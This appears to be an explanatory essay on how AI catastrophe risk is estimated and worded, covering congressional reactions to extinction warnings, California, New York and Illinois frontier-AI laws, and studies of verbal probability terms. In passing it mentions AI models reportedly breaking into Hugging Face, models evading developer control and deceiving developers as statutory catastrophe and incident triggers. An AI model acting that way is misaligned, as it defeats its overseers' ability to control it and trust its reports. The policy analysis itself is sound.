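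Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

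These lawmakers reacted to the warning more than to the number. Solender's article quotes Hubinger's statement that AI "could kill all humans" but leaves out his 10% estimate, and none of the lawmakers in it mentions a probability. Presumably many would have reacted the same way if Hubinger had written 3%.

Sceptics did not engage with the number either. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. President Trump said he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as little more than a fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). He argued that competition, cooperation within the industry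 and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. None of them offered a lower probability, so it is unclear whether they thought the risk was 1% or zero.

Michael was not a neutral party. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael was moving the department's classified work to other companies. Hubinger's employer also had interests, as it was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Some people saw the post as fear marketing, and others saw it as a public relations disaster.

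### Proposals after the warnings

The proposals that members of Congress put forward that week did not depend on a probability:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems.
- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether.
- Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was drafting a bill on "catastrophic risks" with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.
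- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI.

Some of these measures are far more burdensome than others, and only the most burdensome would stop development. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million might still support a kill switch, but would probably oppose a ban. The earlier bill by Hawley and Blumenthal comes closer to using a probability, since it would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely a loss of control is.

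Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* notes that nobody from the major AI companies was due to speak. A private briefing may make it easier for senators to ask naive questions, but it leaves no public record of any estimates the speakers give.

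### Reasons to ask witnesses for a number

Numerical estimates can show disagreements that are hard to see in verbal warnings. Bourgon and Russell both warned the Senate of extinction in 2023. A senator reading their statements could easily conclude that they were equally worried, even if one thought extinction ten times more likely than the other did.

Legislators also particularly want to know what people inside the companies believe. If a senior safety researcher puts the chance of extinction above 10%, Congress can ask the company whether it agrees and, if so, why it is going ahead. A company is less likely to volunteer this in a prepared statement. There is some reason to suspect that such warnings are marketing when they come from current employees, but little reason to suspect this of Coxon, who gave up his shares.

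A hearing has an advantage over a social media post because senators can ask follow-up questions. They could ask Hubinger whether his 10% assumes that Congress does nothing, which possible disaster contributes most to it, and what he would have to see by 2028 to halve it. The answers might be more useful than the original figure, and a later committee could compare them with what had happened since.

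In his 2023 testimony, Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" from AI and biological weapons. Two years later, several companies added safeguards to new models as a precaution against that danger. His warning looks perceptive, but because he gave no probability, it adds little to a record of whether his estimates tend to be too high or too low.

### Definitions, methods and guest lists

Even when speakers are all asked for a number, their answers may not be comparable. At Sanders' panel, one figure was for the death of all humans and another was for the end of civilisation as we know it. Only some of the figures assumed that governments would fail to act, and none had a stated end date. A committee could solve much of this by sending witnesses a precise question in advance, as survey organisers do.

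The lack of an agreed method is harder to solve. According to Axios, "There's no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity." Tegmark's appeal to a technical paper may have made his figure sound like a measurement, but he did not explain to senators how he got from the paper's results to the end of civilisation. A witness who calls a number a rough personal estimate, as Ord did in his evidence to the Lords, is less likely to mislead.

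Estimates by different witnesses may not be independent. Krueger said that Hinton personally puts the risk closer to 50% and lowers his estimate only because other experts disagree. If so, Hinton's familiar estimate of 10% to 20% already includes some of the sceptics' opinions, and a senator who averaged it with a sceptic's figure would be counting those opinions twice.

Whoever chooses the witnesses also strongly influences the numbers. Tegmark had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Krueger initiated that year's statement on extinction, so Sanders could expect high estimates from both. A chair who wanted low estimates could find respected researchers to give them. Politics may also affect what witnesses are willing to say. If lawmakers think less of people who make extreme predictions, as the anonymous Democrat does, a witness who believes the risk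 is 50% has a reason to say 10% or avoid the question.

Schumer's forum dealt with the selection problem better than the later events. Axios (2023) lists Bourgon among the invited participants, alongside Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Amanda Ballantyne, who directs a technology institute for the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. Omaar was there to argue the sceptical case. Schumer asked all of them the same question. If the Senate had published each answer with the person's name and definition of disaster, it would have produced a small survey that anyone could check and repeat.

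## US state laws on frontier AI: severity thresholds and legal standards of risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. All three states set numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but describe its likelihood with words such as "foreseeable" and "material". These words have legal meanings, though none corresponds to a percentage.

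### Four bills and their thresholds

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act after getting legislators to rewrite it using California's weaker law as the base, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

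| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
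| Main duty | Do not release a model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish how the company assesses and manages the risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus yearly audits |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The figures for deaths and damage are severity thresholds, legal triggers that depend on the size of a harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) does not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. SB 53 removed that doubt but doubled the threshold for damage.

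Size alone is not sufficient. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
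- evades the control of its developer or user

Sixty deaths in sixty unrelated accidents would therefore not count. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also does not count a fall in the value of shares as a loss of property. Otherwise, a minor incident could qualify as a billion-dollar catastrophe because share prices fell.

A "catastrophic risk" in these laws is much broader than an existential risk. It covers anything from an event that injures 51 people to one that kills all 8 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's 62% median for 2050 was for an event with a similarly low death threshold. A company using California's definition could estimate a high probability of catastrophic risk even if its staff thought extinction almost impossible.

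### "Foreseeable", "material" and "unreasonable"

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so courts would probably look at how other areas of law use them. In negligence cases, a risk is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, even if it was unlikely. A shopkeeper can foresee that somebody might slip on a wet floor even if only one customer in 10,000 does. For AI, "foreseeable" mainly excludes dangers that nobody could have been expected to think of. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so their companies would find it hard to argue that a loss of control was unforeseeable.

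A risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The best-known test comes from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts applied this test to AI, a 0.1% chance of a million deaths could be material even if a 0.1% chance of 51 injuries was not. They might not apply it, because the AI laws serve a different purpose.

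"Unreasonable", the term in SB 1047, also brings in the cost of precautions. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would remove a risk entirely. Against a loss of $500 million, leaving it out is careless if the probability of harm is above 2%. Against a loss of $100 billion, the limit falls to 0.01%. No single percentage could mark where a risk becomes unreasonable, because the limit depends on what is at stake and what prevention costs.

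If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the formula justifies spending $10 million on a safeguard against a one in 8 billion chance of extinction. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the formula would support almost any affordable safeguard and give a court little help in choosing among them.

SB 1047 listed four considerations, rather than this formula, for judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care": the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. All four concern the developer's conduct, so the state's attorney general could have won a case by showing that a developer had tested its model carelessly, without proving how likely a disaster had been.

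Another provision of the bill came closer to requiring an estimate. Each year, a senior officer of the company would have had to sign a statement assessing the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause and the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them. This resembles the duty in the EU's Code of Practice, but the bill did not specify how to express the assessment.

### What companies have to show under the newer laws

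SB 53 requires large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and decide whether to release a model. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk does not by itself violate the law.

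The "foreseeable and material" standard therefore determines what a developer must write about more than what it may do. In New York, a company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if it fails to publish a required document, conceals an incident it should report, makes a misleading statement or ignores its own framework. In most of these cases, a court can decide whether the company did so without deciding how probable a catastrophe was.

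A company's internal probability estimate could matter in a case about misleading statements. If its staff privately estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe and the company published "very low", the attorney general could use the internal figure as evidence. The company could reply that 10% was very low by its standards, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company had instead published a figure of 0.1%, the statement would be much harder to defend. The rule is meant to make companies honest, but it also gives them a reason to describe risks in words rather than numbers.

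Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. One kind is a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to judge how much the risk has grown, although the laws don't require an estimate of the earlier risk. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether to report a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000, which is a hundredfold increase but still a small chance.

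From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year. California's SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. An early version would have introduced audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, so a company whose framework contains no probabilities could pass the audit without estimating any.

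### Why lawmakers did not choose a percentage

A legislature could set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a probability such as 1% a year, but someone would then have to estimate the risk. If the developer did it, an estimate of 0.9% would be suspect because it falls just under the limit. If a court had to choose between expert witnesses, one might say 20% and another 0.12%, the median estimates of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreements about AI.

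The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported SB 1047 but told legislators that the bill's threshold of $500 million in damage would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A developer would have to predict both that an attack would succeed and what the repairs would cost, and adding a probability would make the assessment harder.

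These are objections to using a percentage for AI now, not to numerical limits in law generally. As Stuart Russell told the US Senate in 2023, the nuclear industry has had to meet numerical limits on accidents. Engineers can calculate how often a reactor's pumps and valves are likely to fail. With AI, courts would have to rely much more on judgement.

### How the test in SB 1047 became easier to meet

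SB 1047 initially set a standard close to certainty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a "positive safety determination", in which a developer would certify that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a model having a hazardous capability. Developers who could not certify this would have to add safeguards, and the committee expected that most could not do so before training.

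| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards |
| June 2024 | Provide "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk |
| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk |

Excluding a possibility means reducing its probability to nearly zero, whereas a developer can meet a standard of "reasonable care" even if a disaster happens despite good precautions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that the final wording did not require anyone to "prove" anything or prevent all harm. Legislators did strengthen the bill in one respect. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) pointed out that developers only had to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, which arguably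 meant only that they had to try their best not to release it. The committee replaced this with a clear prohibition.

The Senate committee acknowledged that reasonableness is a common standard in negligence law, but was concerned that using "reasonable" in so many definitions might leave developers and prosecutors unsure what the bill required. Wiener promised to keep working on the issue, but the final text still relies mainly on that word.

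### Extinction in the debate over SB 1047

Both committees raised the possibility of extinction when explaining why the bill was needed, but neither gave a percentage in that explanation. The Senate committee quoted the 2023 statement on extinction. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

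In a statement supporting the bill, Geoffrey Hinton called the risks "very real" but did not give his usual figure of 10% to 20%. Yoshua Bengio wrote of "meaningful risks to democracies and public safety". Neither had to persuade legislators that extinction was likely, because the bill concerned much smaller disasters. A figure such as 10% might even have distracted legislators from the bill by starting an argument about extinction.

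Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was the most dismissive opponent of SB 1047. It told the Senate committee that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". The committee replied that this contradicted the public warnings of leading researchers and executives. That is a good answer to the claim that the threats are imaginary, but it does not establish how likely they are. Chamber of Progress gave no probability either, though "no basis in reality" presumably means close to zero.

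A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that AI could be dangerous but argued that the bill covered the wrong models, since a small model built for malicious purposes could do more harm than a large one. This dispute is about which models are risky, so an overall probability of catastrophe would not settle it.

In the Senate analysis, Wiener answers the demand for evidence by arguing that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in future models without testing for them. This is a strong argument for making companies run tests, but a weaker one for forbidding a release, because tests can fail to rule out a danger that doesn't exist. If the tests were inconclusive, a developer would still have to judge how large the remaining risk was before deciding whether to release the model.

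The Assembly committee asked whether GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, could cause a critical harm, and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." It also thought that models ten times larger might be "completely harmless", so it let regulators change the size at which the rules would apply. In August, Wiener described the bill to reporters as "light-touch" and a way to "get ahead of the risks", according to Fortune (2024).

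Some of the controversy over SB 1047 had little to do with likelihood. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that misrepresentations of the bill had influenced the final amendments. For example, the Assembly committee had to reassure open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and insisted that any California law be based on "empirical evidence and science".

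Newsom asked for a trajectory analysis, not a probability of catastrophe. Such an analysis would show how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities, which is easier to measure than that probability. But abilities are only one part of the risk, so he would still have needed another way to decide when the risk justified a law.

In his message, Newsom also praised work on "demonstrable risks" and bills on "specific, known risks", yet he wanted to act before a catastrophe happened. These two standards of evidence are hard to combine, because preventing the first catastrophe means acting without evidence from earlier ones. Newsom could have resolved this by explaining what other evidence would be enough, such as a model passing a particular test of its ability to help build a biological weapon.

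His most specific criticism was about the bill's scope. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Like the Chamber of Commerce's objection, these criticisms concern where the risk lies.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". His office cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety and 73% expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about dangerous groups using AI. Both figures appear to come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Wiener's office left out that survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly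 permanent loss of power. The percentages it cited measure how many researchers are worried, but a reader could easily mistake 73% for the chance that something will go wrong.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After the veto, Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and other experts for the analysis he thought was missing, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe. On the most extreme risks, its reasoning runs roughly as follows, with the last premise partly implicit:

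1. Some experts expect extreme harm from frontier AI, and they may be right.
2. If they are right, failing to act now could be extremely costly.
3. Governments do not have to wait for the harm to happen, because modelling, testing and experience with other industries also count as evidence.
4. Some useful measures cost little and would produce better evidence.

The group concluded that California should start with such measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

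The premise that the worried experts may be right is hard to reject but weak. It is true even if they have only a one in a million chance of being right. On its own it cannot justify spending much money, since a legislature could say the same about many other disasters.

The second premise relies on at least a rough judgement of how likely the danger is in the near future. Losing a year matters a great deal if dangerous models are two years away, but a legislature can wait and learn more if they are 40 years away. The group argued that early policy choices shape later ones. This is a good reason to start soon but also a reason to be careful, because a poor early rule can be hard to remove.

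The claim about evidence is stronger. The group noted that people could predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one destroy a city. This shows that evidence need not consist of past disasters, though physicists understood the bomb far better than anyone understands how a future AI system will behave. The group's tobacco example fits AI more closely. Cigarette companies knew more about the harm than the public did, and disclosure rules could have revealed it sooner. The comparison supports asking AI companies what they know, but it doesn't show that they know of comparable harms.

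The argument is strong mainly because the measures cost little. Suppose disclosure rules cost companies $50 million a year and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rules are worth the money if the chance without them is above 0.005% a year. A halt to AI development that had the same effect but cost $50 billion a year would be worth it only if the chance were above 5%. A legislator who does not know whether the risk is 0.01% or 10% can therefore support disclosure, but cannot tell whether a halt would be worth its cost.

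The reasoning also applies to benefits. If those who expect AI to cure major diseases are right, delaying it would be extremely harmful too. This is a serious objection to any rule that would slow AI development, but it matters little for a requirement to publish documents, which causes hardly any delay. The group accepted that policy should balance benefits against risks, and its modest recommendations are consistent with that.

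SB 53 follows the report closely and cites it in its findings. The legislature wrote there that advances in AI "could pose potential catastrophic risk", where "could", "potential" and "risk" each express uncertainty. It mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and asked developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Developers can hardly judge the scale of a risk without some idea of its likelihood, but the legislature left them to estimate that likelihood themselves.

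### New York and Illinois

When New York adopted California's wording, it also changed how its law treated likelihood. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier RAISE text had a narrower liability standard, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. In ordinary English, "probable" suggests more than 50%, though lawyers often use it more loosely. California's phrase, "foreseeable and material", can cover a much less likely event. The rewritten law is broader on this point, but it mostly requires disclosure, so being covered by it is less of a burden for developers.

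New York's findings state only that "there is concern" about catastrophic capabilities, and leave out California's three examples. In Illinois, the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said that if you teach AI to fish, "it might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Her analogy shows how a system could do harm while pursuing an innocent goal, but she gives no probability.

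Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so their shared definition may become a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two. A company can therefore write one risk assessment for all three states.

### Two federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause serious incidents, including loss of control and use as weapons by adversaries. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced system without taking part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

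Unlike the EU's approach, the bill would make an agency with no financial interest in a model's release responsible for estimating its risk. The department also runs laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, so it could use classified knowledge that companies lack. But officials would need the same kind of risk model as a company to estimate a likelihood from test results, and they would have to make many of the same guesses. The bill sets no probability at which the government would have to act and would leave Congress to decide what to do with the results.

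Anthropic's draft proposal uses likelihood to limit the government's power. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

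One argument for involving a court is that blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars, and officials might do it for political reasons or on poor evidence. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and the government suspended foreigners' access to two of its models.

The difficulty is the word "imminent", which concerns how soon the harm would occur as well as how likely it is. The low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, or about 0.09% in any one month if the risk is spread evenly. A judge could find that risk appalling and still conclude that the catastrophe was not imminent. SB 1047 also mentioned imminent risks, but only as one ground for a financial penalty. Its ban on releasing a model applied whenever the risk was unreasonable, even if the harm was years away.

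## What readers take official likelihood words to mean

Readers of a government risk assessment have to decide for themselves what its likelihood words mean, whereas a judge can settle the meaning of "imminent" if a company and a regulator disagree about whether a danger is imminent. A minister who reads that experts consider an AI catastrophe "highly unlikely" might take that to mean 15%, 2% or one in a million.

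Even specialists misread each other's likelihood words. The BBC's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026) reports that when Sherman Kent's CIA report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" in 1951, Kent meant about 65%. The chairman of an important committee told Kent he had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked his own colleagues, who had helped write such reports, and found they had very different numbers in mind.

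### Three readings of "highly unlikely"

The UK government reported in Annex A that many experts saw an existential threat as "highly unlikely". If it was using the yardstick, that phrase means 10–20%, the same as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate.

There is some reason to read the phrase this way, because the Government Office for Science, which wrote the annex, used yardstick terms for its own forecasts. It said frontier models were "almost certain" to become more capable and that a few companies were "highly likely" to develop them. It presumably reprinted the yardstick for readers to use.

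But the Office was reporting the views of academics and company researchers, who don't normally use the terms of British intelligence, so it may not have meant the yardstick. The body of the annex has "very low likelihood" instead, so whoever wrote the summary may have swapped one everyday phrase for another. The yardstick reading also makes the debate hard to understand, because if the calmer experts already put the chance at 10–20%, they had little reason to argue with Hinton.

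| Reading | Probability | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick term | 10–20% | Many of the calmer experts agreed with Hinton |
| Everyday phrase | About 1–10% | They were less worried than Hinton, but still saw a danger far greater than people accept from aircraft |
| Another way of saying "very low likelihood" | No stated limits, perhaps 0–5% | They might have considered the danger serious or negligible |

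In a quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people gave percentages for common expressions of probability. The BBC reports that their answers for "highly unlikely" were mostly between 1% and 10%.

The third reading seems the most natural, but the annex does not settle the matter. The Office could have settled it with a footnote stating whether the yardstick applied to experts' opinions.

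The government's wording about the worried experts has a similar problem. In its discussion paper, it wrote that many experts were concerned that losing control of AI was "a real possibility". That phrase is very close to "realistic possibility", which means 40–50% on the yardstick. A reader who applied the yardstick to both papers would conclude that the calmer experts saw a 10–20% chance of an existential threat and the worried ones a 40–50% chance of losing control. It is doubtful that either group meant this.

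### Phrases that fit almost any probability

Other official phrases can't be converted to numbers. "Insufficient evidence to rule out", also from Annex A, fits any probability above zero. But people usually infer a more specific probability from such phrases, and each person infers a different one. A patient whose doctor cannot rule out cancer, for example, will assume that the chance is high enough to be worth mentioning.

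The International AI Safety Report describes four courses of AI progress as "plausible", but that word doesn't set limits on probability either. It often means that a story makes sense, and a story that makes sense can still be improbable. Adding detail can make a scenario more convincing but less likely, because more things have to happen.

The same report calls the likelihood of losing control "uncertain". The word describes what the authors know about the probability, not how large it is. Someone who cannot decide between 1% and 30% is uncertain and has good reason to worry. Someone who cannot decide between one in a million and one in a billion is also uncertain, but has very little reason to worry.

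Readers learn little about likelihood from the word "could". Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* repeated the Government Office for Science's 2026 finding that AI "could" cause existential harms, but the finding gave no likelihood. When Kucharski asked people whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, they split almost evenly.

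### Two news reports of October 2023

Journalists had to interpret Annex A as soon as it came out. City AM's *No10* and The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* both put the weakest statement about likelihood in the headline, that nobody could rule the threat out. They reported the experts' doubts further down, in different words:

| | City AM | The Journal |
|---|---|---|
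| Likelihood | "Highly unlikely" | "Very low likelihood" |
| Whose view | Experts in the Government Office for Science | Many experts |
| Percentage on the yardstick | 10–20% | None |

Both quotations are accurate, because City AM used the summary and The Journal used the body of the annex. Neither article mentioned the yardstick, on which City AM's phrase means a one in ten to one in five chance. Readers of The Journal would probably have imagined a much smaller chance.

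City AM also presented the estimate as the view of the Office's own experts, although the Office had reported what many experts thought without saying that it agreed. It wrote of AI wiping out the human race, but the Office's definition of existential risk also includes societal collapse. Two articles are too few to judge the press as a whole, but they show that press reports can drop the source and definition of a verbal estimate within a day.

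### How people translate the words

The quiz results suggest that the public and UK intelligence analysts use several of the same terms differently. The BBC gives these figures:

| Phrase | Yardstick | Quiz answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 1–10% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | From 10% to near certainty, average just over 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% | About 50–100%, average just under 75% |

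The first two rows matter most for AI catastrophe. The yardstick gives "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" clearly separate ranges, but the people who took the quiz gave both the same range. If an analyst believes an event has a 15% chance and correctly calls it "highly unlikely", most of them will think the chance is 10% or less. "Realistic possibility" is also an official term, yet it produced the widest spread of answers of all 19 phrases.

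People chose to take part in the quiz, so they may not be typical, and they saw the phrases without context. Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase* that the analysis leaves out answers extremely far from the average, such as those of people who apparently misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", a mistake that real readers also make. The result for "highly unlikely" does not depend on this quiz alone, because in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* the middle half of the answers for that phrase lay between 5% and 10%.

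Words can also carry a message besides the probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with a total of 4,150 people. In one, they gave 481 UK residents forecasts that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". On average, people took "unlikely" to mean 24% and "a small possibility" to mean 19%, so the two phrases conveyed similar probabilities. Their other effects were very different:

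| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Associated the phrase with an outcome outside the range of the climate models | 60% | 11% |

If this carries over to AI, readers of Annex A may have taken "highly unlikely" to mean that the evidence pointed against the danger, or that no research supported the possibility of extinction. "Many experts see a small possibility of an existential threat" would have conveyed a similar probability and led readers to think about how it might happen. An official's choice between these phrases influences readers even if both are equally accurate.

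Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a computer game. Players were less likely to evacuate an area when they heard that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they heard that it had "a small probability".

### Printing the range beside the word

A government can keep its likelihood words and print the percentages next to them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this approach on 924 members of the public, about half of them from Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the reports' writers meant.

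One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the official US scale, and a third could see the percentage range by hovering over the word. The fourth group saw the range in brackets, for example "very unlikely (5–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range shares 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. Together the two ranges cover 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

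Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this measure too harsh. A reader who took "likely" (officially 55–80%) to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, despite staying within the official range. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data by measuring how much of each person's range fell inside the official one.

| What people saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range |
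|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The brackets worked best on every measure. The link had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the people given it clicked on it. Annex A requires more effort from readers than a link does, because the yardstick comes after 132 numbered paragraphs and the sentence about existential risk does not refer to it.

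People also disagreed more about what the low-probability words meant than about the high-probability ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Official statements about AI catastrophe mostly use low-probability words.

Brackets would also help international readers, because organisations define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales, including NATO's. "Highly unlikely" means less than 10% on NATO's scale, but it starts at 10% in the UK, a NATO member.

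Putting numerical ranges beside likelihood words would probably also make writers more careful. If the Government Office for Science had had to write "highly unlikely (10–20%)", somebody would surely have asked whether the experts meant that. But an official can add a range only if the person making the judgement has one in mind, so an official summarising other people's opinions has to ask them first.

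Words without numbers work particularly badly for very low probabilities. The lowest term on the US scale, "almost no chance", officially means 1–5%, but participants in the study by Wintle and colleagues took it to mean more than that. If an expert believes the chance of extinction is one in a million and says there is "almost no chance" of it, listeners may think the chance is several per cent. Saying "less than one in 100,000" would avoid this misunderstanding.

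### The case for keeping to words

The UK government's worry that a number on its own would look too precise applies more strongly to estimates of AI catastrophe than to most intelligence judgements. A reader who sees "12%" may think somebody calculated it and could distinguish a 12% risk from an 11% one.

Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put a score out of ten beside each likelihood word, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Some staff resisted at first because they worried that numbers might give the impression of scientific measurement. The unit's director, Alan Barnes, reported that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements. This is encouraging, but Barnes had promoted the change, and the staff were professionals who knew how uncertain intelligence is.

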